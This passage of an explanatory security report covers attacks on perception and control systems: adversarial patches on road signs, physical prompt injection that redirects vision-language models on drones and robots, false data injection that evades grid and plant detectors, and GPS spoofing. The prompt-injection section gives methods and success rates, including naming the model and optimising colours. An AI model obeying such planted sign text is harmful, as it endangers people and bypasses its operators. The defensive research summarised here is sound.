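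The number of moments falls as the car's speed rises. If a car can detect a sign from 30 metres, travels at 15 metres per second and needs 0.2 seconds to store a detection, it has 30 ÷ (15 × 0.2) = 10 moments. At 2.5 metres per second, close to the speed of the rooftop tests, it has 60, and the same hiding pattern would work only 0.2% of the time. The slow tests may therefore have made the cars look more resistant to hiding patterns than they would be on a road.

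Wang and colleagues also applied this reasoning to patterns they printed, measured outdoors and ran through research models. One method hid a stop sign 57% of the time on average when the attacker had full access to the model, but they calculated that it would succeed on only 6.6% of complete approaches. Against unfamiliar models, the hiding methods' success rates averaged 39% at each moment and 12.6% per approach. False signs did much better against unfamiliar models, with one method succeeding on 64% of approaches, compared with 12% for the hiding method from the same paper.

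The memory cannot fully explain the rooftop results, however, because the one car without it resisted all six stop-sign patterns and the car that failed had it. Manufacturers may also train their models on different data or set different thresholds for reporting a sign, but outsiders cannot inspect either.

A manufacturer that tests only the vision model can therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger. The test needs to measure whether the complete car, at normal road speeds, shows or obeys the right sign in time. It also needs to include false signs, which Wang and colleagues did not try on the four cars, even though their calculations suggest false signs are the larger threat.

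### Signs with written orders

Some experimental drones and vehicles use a vision-language model to choose their actions. An attacker can attempt prompt injection through the camera by writing an instruction on a sign. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (*CHAI*, 2025) and Ling, Hu and colleagues (*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, 2026) tested such signs in simulation and on small robots. The second group calls its attack PPIA. The CHAI figures in the table are for GPT-4o.

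| Attack and task | Where the test ran | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI: a drone chooses a roof for an emergency landing | Simulated images | 73% |
| CHAI: a drone looks for a particular police car | Simulated images | 92% |
| CHAI: a driving system chooses its next action | Photographs of real streets, with the sign added digitally | 82% |
| CHAI: a small robot vehicle faces an obstacle | Printed signs and a real camera | 88% with the sign on the obstacle, 92.5% with it to the side |
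| PPIA: answering questions, planning and navigation | Simulated city and interiors, ten models | Above 70% in most cases |
| PPIA: a ground robot navigates | Printed signs and a real camera, six models | 80% to 98%, depending on the model |

None of these tests used a road car. CHAI also tested a simulated drone flying continuously towards two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but it chose the other in 92% of runs when a sign declared that roof safe.

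Burbano and colleagues used software to search for effective combinations of wording and colour. In the landing task, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours worked 25.5% of the time, and optimising the colours as well raised this to 73%. Signs with good colours but poorly chosen words worked only 6% of the time. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders may not understand an order that the model follows. Optimising a sign for one exact view raised success on that view to 84%, but the sign then worked on only 48% of new views. Signs optimised for many views at once worked on 71% of new views.

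Ling and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, who does not know what the user has asked the model to do. They put instructions on everyday objects such as a paper bag or a poster and addressed the model by the name its operator had given it. In a small trial, all four models followed an instruction that used their own name and ignored one that used another name. Keeping a system's name private may therefore help a little, but two of the models also followed an instruction that used no name.

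The attack's success rate against GPT-4o on the ground robot fell sharply with distance, from 93% at one metre to 36% at five. Larger letters would extend the range. In Ling and colleagues' physical tests, the attack succeeded only 3% to 31% of the time at a viewing angle of 60 degrees, although they describe it as highly robust to viewing angle. They also counted an attack as successful whenever the model's answer contained the attacker's chosen word, which is easier to achieve than a crash.

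Most of the models in these studies date from 2024, and current ones may respond differently, but the weakness was widespread at the time. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites the SCAM benchmark, in which misleading text reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

The robot test also shows how a separate safeguard could help. GPT-4o's written reasoning included a warning that the vehicle might collide if it moved forward, but the model still output a command to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. A simple distance sensor that could stop the wheels regardless of the model's command, like the interlock in the water plant, would have prevented that collision. The sensor would not prevent a wrong turn onto a clear road, because there would be no obstacle to detect.

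### Deciding whether to obey a sign

One defence is to mask text in the image before the model processes it. Ling and colleagues found that masking all text gave the strongest protection, but a vehicle has to read real signs. Masking only suspicious words kept more of the useful text but stopped fewer attacks, since a malicious instruction need not contain any suspicious word. Burbano and colleagues consider accepting instructions only from authenticated sources. They conclude that this can work in a household but not on a public street, where a vehicle may have to obey a stranger directing traffic around an accident.

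Chang and colleagues therefore use separate models to read instructions and to judge them. The first model lists the instructions visible in the scene. The second compares them with the user's request and decides whether they are legitimate safety information. A third then makes the plan. The test cases included both helpful text, such as a notice that a microwave is out of use, and misleading text, so a defence could not score well by ignoring all text.

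The defence raised the share of helpful instructions that GPT-5 followed from 3.7% to 97%, and GPT-5 followed none of the misleading ones with or without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 98% of the helpful instructions with the defence, up from 9.3%, and 3.3% of the misleading ones, down from 11.5%. DeepSeek's model had the weakest result, following only 38% of the helpful instructions with the defence. Most models needed both added steps. With only the step that lists instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 36% of the misleading ones, up from 5.5%, presumably because the list made them more prominent.

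These are good results, but the model that checks the instructions still takes the attacker's text as input. It can reject an instruction that makes no sense in context, but a false detour sign at a plausible junction fits the context, and its wording doesn't show who put it there.

### Masks with a mathematical guarantee

Some defences against printed patterns come with a proof that no pattern below a given size can change the model's answer. The best known is PatchCleanser, which covers parts of the picture with square masks. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied it to German road signs. Their larger model used pictures 128 pixels wide, and they assumed one square pattern of up to 20 by 20 pixels, or 2.4% of the picture. They arranged 36 overlapping masks, each 38 pixels wide, so that at least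 one would completely cover the pattern wherever it was.

Before relying on the defence, engineers test it on a clean picture whose correct answer they know. They apply every pair of the 36 masks, including each mask paired with itself, which makes 36 × 37 ÷ 2 = 666 versions. If the model gives the correct answer for all 666, they can certify the picture.

Suppose an attacker adds a pattern to that picture. The defence applies each of the 36 masks separately. One of them, the covering mask, hides the pattern completely, so the result is identical to the clean picture under the same mask and the model's answer is correct. So if all 36 answers agree, they are all correct.

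If the answers disagree, the defence tests each minority answer by adding every possible second mask to the picture that produced it, and accepts the answer only if it never changes. A wrong answer cannot pass, because one of the second masks covers the pattern. This leaves a clean picture under two masks, and the model has already answered correctly on every such picture. If the correct answer is in the minority, it passes, because no second mask can change it once the first mask covers the pattern. If no minority answer passes, the defence returns the majority answer, which must then be correct. The proof holds for a pattern of any colours in any position, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

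With normally trained models, Saxena and colleagues could at first certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of road-sign pictures, because a mask over the centre hides the digits, and without them a 30 sign looks the same as an 80 sign. Training the models on masked pictures, with extra training on masks near the centre, raised the certified share to 60% for the better model. That model's accuracy on clean pictures was 93.7% with the defence and 97.9% without it. With the defence, its accuracy against actual digital attack patterns was 85.7%. An uncertified picture has no guarantee against attack, though an attacker can't necessarily exploit it.

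PatchCleanser runs the model up to 666 times per picture, or 13,320 times per second for a camera that takes 20 pictures a second. It needs only 36 runs when all the single-mask answers agree, but an attacker can deliberately cause disagreement, so the vehicle's computer must be able to handle the worst case. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by using a single round of masks that covers every possible position several times. The number of runs then grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. Lyu, Lin and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 13.4% higher than PatchCleanser's on standard sets of everyday pictures, but these sets do not include the road signs that caused problems for Saxena and colleagues.

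PatchCleanser's certificate applies to a picture that engineers know is clean, but a car on the road does not have that information. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses up to four masks at once to certify answers even when the picture may already contain a pattern. The tests used ImageNet photographs, 224 pixels wide, in which a real attack had changed the model's original answer. MRCert recovered and certified the correct answer for 35.1% of them when the patterns were 16 pixels wide, and for 24.8% when they were 32 pixels wide. PatchCURE, a leading competitor, certified none in either case. However, MRCert is slow. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each, and a car at 30 mph travels more than 30 metres in that time.

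Another approach is to warn of a possible attack without trying to recover the correct answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes HiCert, which warns when masking part of a picture changes the model's answer or leaves the model with low confidence. For patterns covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, HiCert narrowed the gap between ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy from 9.1 percentage points to 0.1. This could suit a checkpoint, where a guard can look again after a warning. For one photograph of a revolver, the researchers found that competing detectors could not guarantee a warning if a pattern disguised the gun. A warning is less useful in a moving car unless the car has a safe fallback, and an attacker may try to keep the car in that fallback, as in the water plant.

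All these guarantees depend on the assumed size, shape and number of patterns. The two bars on the 35 mph sign covered 19% of its surface, so a proof for one small square does not apply to them. The methods also need a picture that already shows the sign. If a pattern stops an earlier model from finding the sign in the street scene, no picture of it reaches the defence. The methods also cannot protect against a completely false sign, because there is no genuine sign underneath for the masks to recover.

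### Maps, time and other sensors

A car can also check the camera's reading against other information. Of 13 brands with sign recognition, Wang and colleagues found evidence that only one might do this. Official websites and manuals for the others, including all the brands they tested, mention only the camera. The signs on the roof were not on any map, so the tests show only what the cameras did on their own, and the effect of other sources has not been measured.

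Suppose a map lists 95% of stop signs, and the car stops if either the camera detects a sign or the map lists one. The hiding pattern that worked 35% of the time then works only about 2% of the time (0.35 × 0.05), because the map must also lack the sign. The false sign still works 65% of the time. If the car instead stops only when the camera and map agree, false signs almost never work, but the car ignores the 5% of real signs missing from the map, including many at roadworks. A map also helps only if the car has its correct position, and attackers can forge satellite navigation signals.

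Checking for consistency over time involves a similar trade-off, because it blocks more false signs but makes real signs easier to hide. Three of the cars that Wang and colleagues tested stored a sign that had been visible for only a second. If a car must detect a sign at three or more of ten moments before storing it, rather than at just one, the false sign with 10% success at each moment gets through 7% of the time instead of 65%. But the hiding pattern with 90% success at each moment then works 93% of the time instead of 35%.

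The right threshold therefore depends on which mistake is worse for each sign. Missing a stop sign can cause a collision at a junction, so the car should accept one after few detections, at least on roads where a sudden stop is not dangerous. For a sign that raises the speed limit, a false detection is worse than a missed one, so the car should require more evidence. The car can also check whether a sign stays in one place and appears steadily larger as the car approaches. This would catch an image projected briefly onto a wall, but a well-made poster would pass the check.

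Lidar and radar provide more independent evidence because they measure distance directly. Lidar, for example, times the echoes of laser pulses. A sticker that makes the camera's model miss a pedestrian does not remove the pedestrian's echo, and a picture of a pedestrian on a flat wall returns only the wall's echo. These sensors help much less with reading signs, since speed-limit signs for 30 and 80 have the same shape.

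Attackers can also deceive lidar by firing a laser at the sensor. The laser can insert false echoes, so that the car registers an object that is not there, or drown out real echoes. Burbano and colleagues list this among the established attacks and cite a 2025 study by Sato and colleagues on how realistic it is against vehicles at high speed and long distance. Aiming a laser at a moving sensor takes more skill and equipment than putting up a poster. Some lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which makes it harder to send false echoes that match, but an attacker can still blind the sensor with light.

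Combining sensors (sensor fusion) therefore makes an attack harder but not impossible. As with the two probes in the water plant, the protection is much weaker if one attack can deceive both sensors. Burbano and colleagues also cite work on 3D-printed objects shaped to deceive driving systems that use both a camera and lidar.

The car also needs a rule for what to do when its sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, one false lidar echo can cause an emergency stop on a motorway. If it waits for a second sensor to agree, a sticker that makes the camera's model miss a pedestrian also makes the car ignore the lidar's correct warning. Slowing down at the first disagreement gives the car time to collect more readings and shortens its braking distance if the obstacle is real. An attacker can still use this rule to slow traffic, but that is usually less dangerous than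 a collision or a sudden stop.

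## Detecting false measurements in grids, plants and navigation

The instruments in a power grid or a water plant can be checked against one another because they all measure parts of one connected process. For example, water that flows into a tank has to raise the level, and power that enters a junction has to leave it. An attacker who falsifies one reading may therefore have to falsify others to match. Operators have long used such checks to find faulty meters, and researchers have since added machine-learning models that flag unusual patterns.

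### Estimates and residuals

A grid has more meters than it strictly needs. The control centre uses the surplus to estimate the grid's state, the set of quantities that determines all the others. In a simplified grid model these are the voltage angles, which govern how much power flows along each line. Engineers write the relation between readings and state as

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of *m* readings, x is the list of *n* unknown quantities that make up the state, and e is the list of meter errors. H is a matrix that gives the readings perfect meters would show for any state. It depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. The estimate x̂ is the state that fits the readings best, with more weight on the more accurate meters:

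x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W holds the weights. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the readings and the values the estimate predicts. If the residual exceeds a threshold that ordinary meter errors rarely reach, the software reports bad data.

Suppose two gauges on one water tank read 5.0 and 5.1 metres. The state is a single number, the level, and H is a column of two ones because each gauge should show the level. With equal weights, the estimate is the average, 5.05, and each reading differs from it by a residual of 0.05. If the first gauge sticks at 4.0, the estimate falls to 4.55 and both residuals grow to 0.55, which would trigger an alarm set at 0.2.

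Now suppose an attacker lowers both readings by 1 metre, to 4.0 and 4.1. The estimate moves from 5.05 to 4.05, but the residuals are still 0.05, so no alarm goes off. A controller that tries to hold the tank at 5 metres then adds almost a metre of water, perhaps enough to make it overflow.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same thing can happen in a grid of any size. The attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings. If a = Hc for some list c, the estimate moves by exactly c, and the new residual is

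(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the same as the residual before the attack, so lowering the alarm threshold would not help detect it. In the tank, c is −1 and a is −1 for each gauge.

The attacker has to know H and control the right meters. In simulations of a grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues usually needed to alter 10 meters to shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount. An attacker who searched for the easiest quantity to change needed to alter only 4. An attacker who controlled a random set of meters needed 30% to 70% of the total for a reasonable chance of success. Power companies usually keep their grid configurations secret, but Liu and colleagues point out that a commercial mapping system already covered the major lines and substations of North America.

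Liu and colleagues used a simplified, linear model of power flow. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, repeated the attack against a full, non-linear estimator on a simulated grid with 14 junctions. An attacker with exact knowledge shifted one angle by 4 degrees without setting off any alarms. But attackers who knew only part of the layout made large, inconsistent changes and were the easiest to catch.

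Extra physical relations make the attacker's task harder. For a tank,

change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ area

If a tank with an area of 20 square metres takes in 10 cubic metres an hour and releases 6, its level should rise by 0.2 metres an hour. A sudden drop of 1 metre would leave 20 cubic metres unaccounted for. The attacker therefore has to falsify the flow meters as well, or lower the gauge readings so slowly that the mismatch looks like ordinary meter error.

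*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) derived such rules automatically from records of normal operation, mainly to screen training data for poisoning. It also tested them on attacks recorded at SWaT, a small working water treatment plant built for research. A set of five rules detected 12 of the 35 attacks, and a set of nine detected 20. Such rules cannot cover a stage of the plant that has no meters, and they miss changes small enough to pass for normal noise.

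### Learned anomaly detectors

A residual test checks whether the readings agree with each other. A learned detector can also check whether they describe a normal situation. If the tank's level has always been near 5 metres at three in the morning, a reading of 4.05 metres is suspicious even though both gauges agree. A learned detector can therefore catch an attack of the form a = Hc. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only the residual.

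How well a detector works depends heavily on its inputs. Hoque and colleagues trained one detector on residuals and simulated network traffic. It caught 6% of these attacks and raised false alarms on 6% of normal readings, so it was no better than chance. Another detector, trained on the meter readings themselves, scored 0.97 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms.

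Detectors for plants commonly use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings. It reproduces unfamiliar readings badly, and a large error triggers the alarm. Training it requires no examples of attacks, which is useful because plants have recorded very few. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tested an autoencoder on data from WADI, a water-distribution testbed in Singapore, and from BATADAL, a simulated town network. The autoencoder flagged 68% of the moments under attack at WADI and 60% in BATADAL, and about 1% of the normal moments in each.

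Because attacks on real plants are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose an attacker falsifies a plant's readings for one hour in a year. The detector flags 68% of that hour, but it also flags 1% of the other 8,759 hours, or about 88 hours. Less than 1% of the flagged time is then a real attack. This problem is harder to see in testbed data, where attacks are more common. About 12% of the points in SWaT's test data are under attack, according to *SRLR* (2025). That paper also compares detectors on a system that controls grid frequency. A recurrent neural network caught 97% of the attacked points, and 99% of its alarms were correct. A detector called DAGMM caught every attacked point, but only 16% of its alarms were correct.

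Hoque and colleagues trained a detector on the headers of real control-system messages, which show each message's sender, type and time. At a false-alarm rate of 2.4% per two-minute window, staff would get about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift. The detector caught 87% of replayed messages and 98% of attacks that blocked reports, but only 11% of attacks that changed a value inside a message, because headers do not contain the values.

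A detector's score also depends on how researchers split the data. Hoque and colleagues cut recordings into half-second windows. When they shuffled the windows before dividing them into training and test sets, their detector scored 0.96, partly because many test windows had near-copies in the training set. When they trained on earlier windows and tested on later ones, the score averaged 0.88. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that even the ranking of detectors can change with the measure and the test procedure. A plant should therefore ask a vendor for results on data from its own process, recorded after the training data, with false alarms counted per shift.

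### Attackers who know the detector

Autoencoders have much lower detection rates when attackers try to evade them. Erba and colleagues found that an attacker who knew the detector and altered 4 of the 82 WADI sensors in the test cut detection from 68% to 12%. Detection fell to 31% when the attacker knew only that the plant used some learned detector, but could record normal readings and alter every sensor.

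Replaying old, normal readings from every sensor was even simpler, and it cut detection to 7% at WADI and to zero in BATADAL. Replaying readings from only some of the sensors in BATADAL usually made the attack easier to detect, because the old readings clashed with the current ones. Replay reduced detection only when the attacker controlled at least 40 of the 43 sensors. This makes replay harder to use against plants whose sensors report through several separate controllers, although the more sophisticated attacks did not have this weakness.

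The researchers also ran the detector live at WADI. In seven hours without attacks, it raised two false alarms, each lasting ten minutes. It then caught most of the team's five manipulations when they were done openly, but none when the team concealed them.

That detector is several years old, but Hoque and colleagues reported a similar drop in 2026. Their detector's score fell from 0.97 to 0.33 when the attacker searched for false states that the detector would accept. All of these states were physically possible under the simplified grid model. In a related test on a grid with some unmetered lines, the detector caught only 26% of the attacks. Retraining it on examples of such attacks raised this to 53% but lowered its score on ordinary data from 0.89 to 0.84.

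Such attackers can sometimes succeed even though their false readings must be consistent with each other. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) describes attacks that pass both the physical check and the learned detector. A grid is in many different normal states over a year, so an attacker can often find a false state that looks normal. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) adds that large neural networks may reproduce small false changes accurately, which leaves little error to trigger an alarm.

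### Slow attacks and sequences of decisions

An attacker can also introduce the false shift gradually. Hoque and colleagues tested two detectors against gradual attacks. A trend test predicts the next estimate from recent ones and raises an alarm when the accumulated prediction error grows too large. A pattern test learns which combinations of angles occur in normal operation and measures how far the current estimate is from them. The table gives the share of 50 simulated attacks that each test detected.

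| False shift per time step | 14 junctions, trend test | 14 junctions, pattern test | 118 junctions, trend test | 118 junctions, pattern test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

The trend test fails against slow attacks because its predictions gradually adapt to the false trend. The pattern test responds to the total shift, however slowly it builds up. Hoque and colleagues set both tests to give false alarms in about 5% of normal runs, so the pattern test's advantage does not come from raising more false alarms. An attacker who changes many angles together, in a combination that looks normal, could still evade the pattern test.

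A missed attack may have had little effect. At 0.02° per step, the false shift on the smaller grid had reached only about 0.46° when the run ended, compared with 4° in the sudden attack. The operator needs to know how much physical harm an attacker can do before an alarm, which a detection rate alone does not show.

Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, judge attacks in this way, by their effect over a sequence of decisions. They describe the target as a set of states with rules for moving between them. A self-driving car, for example, may be keeping its lane, decelerating, parking or stopped. In each state, the attacker has some chance *α* of forcing a chosen action, and otherwise the car does what it would have done anyway:

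chance of a given next state = *α* × (1 if the forced action leads there, otherwise 0) + (1 − *α*) × its normal chance

Standard methods then find the attacker's best choice in every state. Suppose a car is keeping its lane and the attacker wants it to stop on the road. False inputs can make it decelerate 80% of the time, but can then make it stop only 10% of the time. They can make it start parking only 40% of the time, but can then make it stop 60% of the time. Ignoring the car's normal behaviour and repeated attempts, the attack works 8% of the time through deceleration and 24% through parking. Engineers who tested only the lane-keeping state would strengthen the defence against deceleration, even though the attack is more likely to succeed through parking.

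The paper is a work in progress, with example scenarios but no tests on vehicles, and it leaves defence to later work. In one example, though, a car that overtakes obstacles will not stop for a single false one, which suggests that changing the rules for moving between states can defeat an attack without improving the vision model.

The same reasoning applies to alarms. An attacker at a water plant might first trigger false alarms that each look harmless by themselves, and falsify the readings that matter only after the staff mute the detector.

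### Satellite navigation

Researchers study false data in grids mostly through simulation, but ships and aircraft receive false satellite signals every day. A GPS receiver measures its distance to several satellites and solves for four unknowns, which are its three coordinates and its clock error. With more than four satellites in view, it can run a residual test, which checks whether the measurements agree with each other. The test will usually detect a forged signal from one satellite if the error is large, but it won't detect a complete and consistent set of forged signals. Forging signals takes little power because the real ones are very weak after travelling more than 20,000 kilometres.

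Interference affects around 900 flights a day, according to a researcher quoted in Hunt's (2026) *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*. Other counts are hard to compare because one event may affect many flights, and many counts combine spoofing with jamming, which blocks the signal instead of faking it. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, while a separate working group estimated 41,000 spoofed flights in one month. Shukla's (2026) *GPS Jamming Explained* reports that India's government confirmed 1,951 cases of GPS interference between November 2023 and November 2025.

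The number of ships affected by navigation interference rises quickly in wartime. On 28 February 2026, within a day of the first US-Israeli strikes on Iran, interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in the region, making some appear to be at airports or a nuclear power plant. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) attributes that figure to the shipping intelligence firm Windward. Shukla gives Windward's count for 7 March as more than 1,650. The problem extends beyond this war. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) describes a Georgia Tech study that found spoofing concentrated in 22 places.

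A false GPS position can spread through many systems. Ships broadcast their GPS positions to each other to avoid collisions, and Kassas's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* describes how spoofing fills those broadcasts with "ghost ships". In aircraft, GPS also feeds the clocks, the weather radar and the system that warns of nearby ground, so a false position can set off a "pull up" command at a safe altitude. Pilots sometimes switch these warnings off, which leaves the aircraft without that protection. The president of the international pilots' federation told Hunt he feared that crews would stop trusting the warnings.

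Receivers can look for signs of spoofing, such as sudden jumps in signal strength, position or time. With several antennas, they can also check whether the signals all come from one direction, as they would from a single transmitter on the ground. Galileo, the European satellite system, signs its navigation messages cryptographically. This prevents a spoofer from inventing messages, but not from rebroadcasting genuine ones with a delay, which makes the satellites seem farther away.

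Inertial sensors calculate movement from acceleration and rotation, so they need no outside signal. In a typical airliner, their error grows by roughly a nautical mile an hour. They expose a sudden jump of several miles in the reported position, but a spoofer who shifts it slowly can stay within that margin of error, much like the slow attacks on the grid. Pilots can also fall back on radar and ground-based transmitters, as they did around Dallas in 2022, when spoofing delayed more than 230 departures, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*.

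GAO, the US government's audit office, reported in November 2026 that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no tools for detecting spoofing as it happens. The FAA investigates only after someone reports an incident, and its officials blamed budget constraints. GAO made nine recommendations and wants the FAA to start with a full assessment of the threats.

### Defences and their costs

Stopping an attacker from altering readings is safer than relying on recognising false ones. The strongest defence is to authenticate every sensor. Each sensor adds a code to its message, computed from the reading and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message whose code does not match. A counter in each message stops an attacker from reusing old messages. An attacker on the network then can't change a reading unnoticed. Authentication does not help if the attacker tampers with the probe or steals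 the key. Erba and colleagues point out that an attacker could also falsify readings after they arrive, on the machine that runs the detector.

The main cost is replacing equipment, because many field devices are decades old and do not support authentication. Staff also have to manage the keys, and a mistake with a key can cut off a working sensor.

If an operator cannot authenticate everything, protecting some of the readings can be enough. In the tank, one protected gauge makes the attack visible, because the attacker can lower only the other one. In a grid, an undetectable attack must leave every protected reading unchanged. If H′ is the part of H that belongs to the protected meters, the attacker needs

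H′c = 0

When the protected meters alone can determine the state, the only solution is c = 0, so the attacker cannot move the estimate without changing the residual. Determining the state takes at least *n* protected meters. Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls *m* − *n* + 1 or more meters can always construct an undetectable attack.

For the tank, *n* is 1. The grid with 300 junctions has 299 unknown angles, so full protection requires securing at least 299 of its 1,122 meters, or about 27%. An operator who can afford fewer has to choose which quantities to protect and leave others exposed. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) lists tamper-proof controllers with encryption and independent measurement units as ways to provide this protection, and describes the capital cost as high.

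Sensors that work on different physical principles give weaker protection. A tank might have a pressure gauge at the bottom and an ultrasonic gauge at the top. Foam on the water may distort the ultrasonic reading but will barely affect the pressure reading. Like the interlock's analyser, the second gauge needs its own wiring. Readings from different types of instrument also differ more in normal use, so staff must accept more false alarms or a looser threshold. Buying and calibrating a second type adds cost. For ships and aircraft, Kassas proposes using signals from communications satellites as an independent source of position.

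An operator can also send a test signal through the process and check whether the readings respond as expected. The plant might open a drain valve for a few minutes at a random time, which lowers the tank level by a predictable amount. A replayed recording would not show the fall. Erba and colleagues assumed a control room that never runs such tests, so their success rates do not apply to a plant that does. But an attacker who can see the valve command and knows the size of the tank can calculate the fall and include it in the false readings. The tests also disturb the process and wear out the valve.

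Chen and colleagues studied a related method for grids, in which the operator changes the reactance of some lines. Reactance is the property that determines how much power flows for a given difference in angle:

flow = angle difference ÷ reactance

Suppose two lines, each with a reactance of 0.5, connect a junction to the rest of the grid. To make the junction's angle look 0.1 higher, an attacker adds 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 to the reading on each line. If the operator has changed one line's reactance to 0.4, the attacker needed to add 0.25 to that line's reading. The two false readings now imply different angles, and the mismatch appears in the residual.

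Chen and colleagues tested this against attacks designed to evade both the residual test and a learned detector. In simulations, a pool of differently trained detectors identified the attacks with up to 94.2% accuracy. Combining the pool with moderate changes in reactance raised the accuracy above 99%. Changing the reactance alone worked only with large changes, which make the grid noticeably more expensive to run. The combined method needs special equipment on the lines, and its detectors must be retrained after each change. It protects the grid only while the attacker does not know the new values.

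## Handling false and forged alarms in public-safety systems

A false alarm in a water plant usually wastes staff time, but one from a weapon detector can bring armed officers, and a mistake in an emergency call centre can send an ambulance to the wrong address. Most alarms in public-safety systems are false, as they are in the plant, because real threats are rare.

### Why most alarms are false

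Suppose a weapon detector checks ten million images of people a day and raises one false alarm per million images. That makes ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. Suppose also that one person a year carries a real weapon past the cameras, and that the detector has a 90% chance of catching it. Then:

share of alarms that are real = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 3,650) ≈ 1 in 4,000

Detecting every weapon would hardly improve this figure. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to raise only one false alarm in about four billion images. The vendor can reduce false alarms by raising the confidence score required for an alarm, but the detector will then miss more real guns.

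Human checks help much more. If a reviewer looks at the picture behind each alarm and passes on 95% of the real weapons and 2% of the false alarms, 73 false alarms a year remain and about one alarm in 86 is real. If a guard then looks at the scene directly and passes on 95% of the real weapons and 5% of the remaining false alarms, fewer than four false alarms a year remain and nearly one alarm in five is real. However, the two checks lower the chance of catching the weapon from 90% to 81%. As with the plant's two probes, the calculation assumes independent mistakes, so a second reviewer who looked at the same blurred picture would add much less.

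These figures cover only accidents. Someone who wants to cause a false alarm can carry a toy gun past a camera, which takes none of the skill needed to design a sticker that fools a vision model. They might want to send armed officers to a particular person, draw officers away from somewhere else, or wear out the reviewers so that they dismiss the next alarm. A more accurate model gives little protection against a convincing toy, so safety depends on how people respond to the alert.

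### The alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, police officers drew their guns on a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and then handcuffed and searched him. He had been holding a bag of crisps. The county's schools use Omnilert, a weapon detector that works with their existing security cameras. Trained staff in the school system's central safety office review each alert. If they validate it, they notify the police, and if they cancel it, nobody is supposed to act. Other administrators receive the alerts and cancellations only for awareness. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

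| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

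The human review was quick and correct. The reviewers cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported it, and one of them worked with the police. But the principal did not know about the cancellation, and the precinct was not part of the review. The report that reached the first officer described a person with a weapon, although three people had already rejected the doubtful image behind it.

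Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving complaints and reported in November. According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal had opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. The investigators noted that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the separate text message announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed that message only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

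This kind of failure is more likely when an alert goes to many people, because any one of them may miss the cancellation. Suppose each recipient has a 95% chance of noticing it in time, independently of the others. With 15 recipients, the chance that all of them notice is 0.95^15, or about 46%. With three, it is about 86%. Most people who miss a cancellation will do nothing, but one call to the police is enough to start an armed response.

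The inspector found that the system had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police, so human review was stopping nearly all of them. With this many alerts, even rare mistakes after review can lead to needless police responses. Suppose reviewers correctly cancelled all 3,650 of the yearly false alarms in the earlier example, but someone missed one cancellation in 500 and called the police. That would cause about seven needless responses a year.

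### The replies and the changes

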